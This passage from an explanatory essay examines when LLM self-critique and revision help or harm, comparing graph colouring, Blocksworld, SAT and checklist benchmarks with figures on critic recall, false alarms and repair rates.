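The two cases differ in at least six ways, any of which might explain why review helps one and harms the other.

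| Possible explanation | The missing word | The yogurt problem |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is written in the prompt | "Catch" is on the list | The prompt doesn't give the right total |
| A violation is local | One word is absent | A wrong step changes everything after it |
| The parts can be checked independently | "Dog" has no bearing on "catch" | The total depends on the daily cost |
| Checking needs less work than writing | A search through one sentence | Much the same work as solving the problem |
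| Checking doesn't repeat the process that caused the error | Searching is unlike composing | The review does the same kind of arithmetic |
| Many outputs are acceptable | Countless sentences | Only $75 |

These explanations concern different parts of the break-even arithmetic. A written rule, independent parts, an easy check and a separate process should all raise the critic's recall and reduce its false alarms. Local violations and a wide choice of acceptable outputs should make repairs easier and needless revisions less harmful. Required-word tasks have all six advantages, so we can't tell from them which ones matter. To find out, we need tasks that have only some of the advantages, or tasks that have all six but where the loop still does badly.

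### Six advantages and still a failure

Word limits already show that a written rule is not enough, since models often misjudge whether a text meets them.

Graph colouring is a more demanding test. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. The task is to colour every point, using a limited number of colours, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This puzzle has all six advantages. The prompt states the rule and lists the lines, each violation involves a single line, and each line can be checked separately. Checking the colours at both ends of a line is much easier than finding a valid colouring, and is a very different task. A puzzle also has several valid solutions, if only because the colours can be swapped.

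*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 of these puzzles, with an average of 24 lines each. GPT-4 solved 16 on the first attempt. When it also acted as the critic for up to 15 rounds, only one final answer was correct. GPT-4 had produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the runs. In 39 of them, the critic wrongly reported a clash between two points. In the other, the correct colouring came after the last review, so the critic never checked it.

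*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), a larger study, added the Game of 24, the arithmetic puzzle mentioned earlier, and two planning puzzles. In Blocksworld, the model plans a series of moves to rearrange stacked blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the usual action names replaced by unrelated words such as "succumb". GPT-4 received only a right-or-wrong verdict from the program in the table.

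| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Program as critic | GPT-4's recall | GPT-4's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 93% | 96% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 90% | 21% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 81% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 99.5% | 97% |

GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It rejected incorrect colourings at almost the same rate, so its verdict gave practically no information about whether a colouring was correct.

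The most informative comparison here is between the two versions of Blocksworld. They have the same rules, the same dependence between moves and the same number of valid plans, so any explanation based on the structure of the task should apply equally to both. Yet self-critique raised GPT-4's score by 15 points on the version with familiar action names and eliminated its few successes on the version with strange names. GPT-4 could check the familiar actions much more accurately than the same actions under strange names. The improvement also shows that self-critique can help even when the parts of a task aren't independent, since whether a Blocksworld move is possible depends on the moves before it.

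Kamoi and colleagues had expected the Game of 24 to suit self-correction. GPT-4's verdicts were fairly good, but a long loop requires more reliable ones. If the critic has an independent 10% chance of accepting each wrong answer, there's about an 80% chance that it will accept one within 15 rounds and end the loop. The drop from 5% to 3% is only two puzzles, so the safer conclusion is that self-critique produced none of the large gain possible with a program.

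### When easy checks do help

The failure on graph colouring could suggest that models can't benefit from a check that is easier than the task. Stechly and colleagues argue roughly this. In computer science, checking is easier than solving if a program needs fewer steps to do it, but they point out that this difference has little bearing on a model that mostly retrieves approximate matches from its training data.

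Results on SAT, the logic task described earlier, are evidence that the argument doesn't hold for all models. A SAT formula is a list of short clauses, and a solution has to satisfy every clause, as a colouring has to satisfy every line. Stav and colleagues found that unaided revision improved all five models they tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%, and neither model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

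These models are much newer than the 2023 GPT-4, but the prompts also differed. The SAT prompt required the model to check every clause step by step. The graph-colouring prompt required GPT-4 to reply with a fixed phrase if the colouring was correct and otherwise to name the clashing points, which left it little space to work through the lines. We therefore can't separate the effect of the better models from that of the better prompt using these two studies.

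Splitting a task into independent checks helps only if each check is very accurate, because false alarms add up, as they do when a request has many rules. A critic with an independent 5% chance of seeing a false clash at each of 24 lines would reject 71% of correct colourings. To reject fewer than 5%, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per line.

The SAT experiment also doesn't meet either of Huang and colleagues' two conditions for a fair test. The first prompt didn't ask for a clause-by-clause check, and Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with fresh attempts that used the same amount of computation.

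### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Finding a mistake and repairing it can be tested separately on reasoning tasks too. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake in each. The five tasks include sorting words alphabetically and closing brackets in the right order. The bracket task resembles checking that JSON is valid.

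A mistake could be as simple as a missing word. In one solution, PaLM 2 had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step put three words in order but left out "hypochlorite". The last step included it again, so the final answer was correct despite the mistake in the reasoning.

People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. The best model, GPT-4, identified the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time. Asking about each step separately helped models find mistakes but also made them reject more mistake-free solutions, as expected from the arithmetic for graph colouring.

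The team then tested whether PaLM 2 could repair the faulty step. Software deleted the step, and PaLM 2 wrote a different one and continued from there to a new answer. For comparison, the team repeated the procedure with a randomly chosen step.

| Task | GPT-4 located the mistake | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 44% | 24% | 12% |
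| Tracking shuffled objects | 65% | 44% | 20% |
| Logical deduction | 68% | 37% | 22% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 43% | 18% | 11% |
| Closing brackets | 44% | 18% | 5% |

Knowing the mistake's location helped on every task, so failure to find mistakes was clearly part of the problem. But the paper's title somewhat overstates the model's ability to correct them. Even with the true location, 56% to 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong after one repair. PaLM 2 also didn't have to interpret a criticism or edit its own text, because the software had already removed the bad step and everything after it.

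The idea of a "local" violation needs refining, because a local fault can require changes elsewhere. A model can add a missing word to a sentence without disturbing the rest, but when it corrects a wrong step in a calculation, it must also redo every later step that depends on it.

Graph colouring has the same difficulty. In one three-colour example from the study's appendix, a line joins points 9 and 11, which have the same colour. Each also has neighbours in both other colours, so recolouring either one removes this clash and creates another. A correct solution requires changes elsewhere in the graph. This may be why detailed feedback helped so little there. GPT-4 solved 38% of the puzzles when the program reported only that an answer was wrong, 37% when it named one clash and 34% when it listed them all. Fifteen fresh attempts with no feedback did just as well, at 40%. On Blocksworld,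 where naming the first faulty move shows how much of the plan still works, the same extra detail raised the score from 60% to 87%.

The number of acceptable outputs is misleading for a similar reason. A good draft is more likely to survive revision if most small changes would leave it acceptable. Almost any addition to the frisbee sentence is harmless. A colouring may have many valid alternatives, but they are rare among the millions of possible colourings, so a needless revision will usually make it invalid.

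### Checking by doing the work again

The yogurt review was more a second attempt at the problem than a check, and a second attempt can go wrong in the same way as the first. Repeating the work can still help, though. Huang and colleagues found that taking the most common of nine independent answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 88.2%. When several copies of the model debated their answers instead, accuracy with nine responses was only 83.0%.

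Independent attempts help because random slips tend to differ, so the right answer can win the vote. A reviewer that sees the first answer is no longer independent, and in the self-correction loop its new answer replaces the old one without a vote. Neither method fixes a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. The explanation that the model is repeating the same process is therefore strongest for systematic errors, such as consistently underestimating the length of a text.

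### When the criteria are hidden

Many requests don't state everything a good answer needs. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4.1 judges whether the response satisfies each one.

Most checklist items concern content rather than format. In one statistics problem, one item is whether the response correctly labels six statements as true or false, and another is whether it constructs a specific counterexample for those it labels false. The benchmark is therefore closer to a reasoning task than to a test of word limits, even though its checklists look like lists of constraints.

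The models could revise up to four times. The scores are the share of problems for which a response satisfied the whole checklist.

| What the model received before revising | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First response | 29.5% | 18.7% |
| No feedback | 31.3% | 20.8% |
| The full checklist, without marking which items it had missed | 75.8% | Not tested |
| The items it had missed | 94.7% | 98.4% |

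Without feedback, Gemini gained 1.8 points, one of the larger gains, but the share of individual items it satisfied fell slightly, from 72.5% to 71.4%. It did far better with the checklist, even though it still had to work out which items it had missed. In another condition, the models received feedback on only half of the items, and they fixed most of the problems they were shown but made little progress on the others.

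This is weaker support than it first appears for the explanation that models need a written rule, because the team derived most of the checklists from reference answers, and an item can give away part of the solution. An item that tells a model to include a particular intermediate result is a hint as well as a criterion. GPT-4.1 also scored the final responses on the same items, so a model could succeed by addressing each one directly. The 98.4% shows that Claude could follow specific instructions about content, which is easier than correcting an argument when told only that it contains a fault.

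Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, used feedback that revealed less. GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, and the full solution where one was available, and explained what was wrong with each attempt. Software hid the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 had up to ten rounds to correct themselves.

Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the team's estimate of what they could achieve by using all the feedback. On difficult science questions from GPQA, the gap was 3% to 8%. The team had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that remained in Claude's answers on four of the test sets. In 63% to 100% of these errors, the feedback was sound but Claude failed to use it.

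The cause is unclear. Models were no more resistant when they were confident in their first answer, when the subject was familiar or when the problem needed more steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. One hint comes from multiplication, where the Claude models became almost perfect with ordinary five-digit numbers, but no model exceeded 20% when the problem used unfamiliar arithmetic rules. This resembles the contrast between the two versions of Blocksworld, although the feedback was also less reliable for the unfamiliar rules.

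So a better critic alone would not have fixed these models' reasoning. But the comparison with checkable constraints is uneven, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which repaired nearly every exact-length violation, are much newer than the models in this experiment.

### Newer results on reasoning

The 2026 evidence suggests that models can sometimes correct their own reasoning. Stav and colleagues also tested BBEH questions with open answers, and all five models improved by 1.4 to 11.7 points. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose by 6.1 points on multi-step arithmetic and 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles, both of which involve long chains of dependent steps.

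The team had two language models rate how easy each type of BBEH question was to verify. Types with higher ratings tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.65), but there were large exceptions. Bracket matching had the highest rating and gained only 3.1 points, while the logic-grid puzzles had a fairly low rating and gained the most. Types that needed more reasoning also tended to gain more. One possible reason is that the critique supplied reasoning missing from the first attempt, since the first prompt asked for a "precise short answer", or words to that effect.

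A score can also rise when revision spoils most of a model's correct answers. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5% even though it spoiled 77% of its correct answers and fixed 12% of its wrong ones. The score rose only because nearly nine in ten answers were wrong to begin with. At those rates, revision would lower the score of any model that started above about 14%.

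Other results suggest that models can find many faults on their own. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a large model fixed 70% of the problems in responses from real user data without feedback and 89% with it, while a smaller model fixed 26% and 53%. These figures cover only faulty responses, so they leave out the harm done when a model wrongly finds fault with a good one. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models, both ordinary ones and those trained to reason.

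*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* notes that if a model already checks its work while reasoning, a test of later revision measures only what the extra pass adds. In the RefineBench experiments, DeepSeek-R1 did much of its checking in the first turn. Its reasoning was 70% shorter in the second turn, and the share of checklist items it satisfied fell from 44.8% to 34.5% over five turns. But Lee and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to AIME problems over several turns without feedback, although each problem has only one correct answer.
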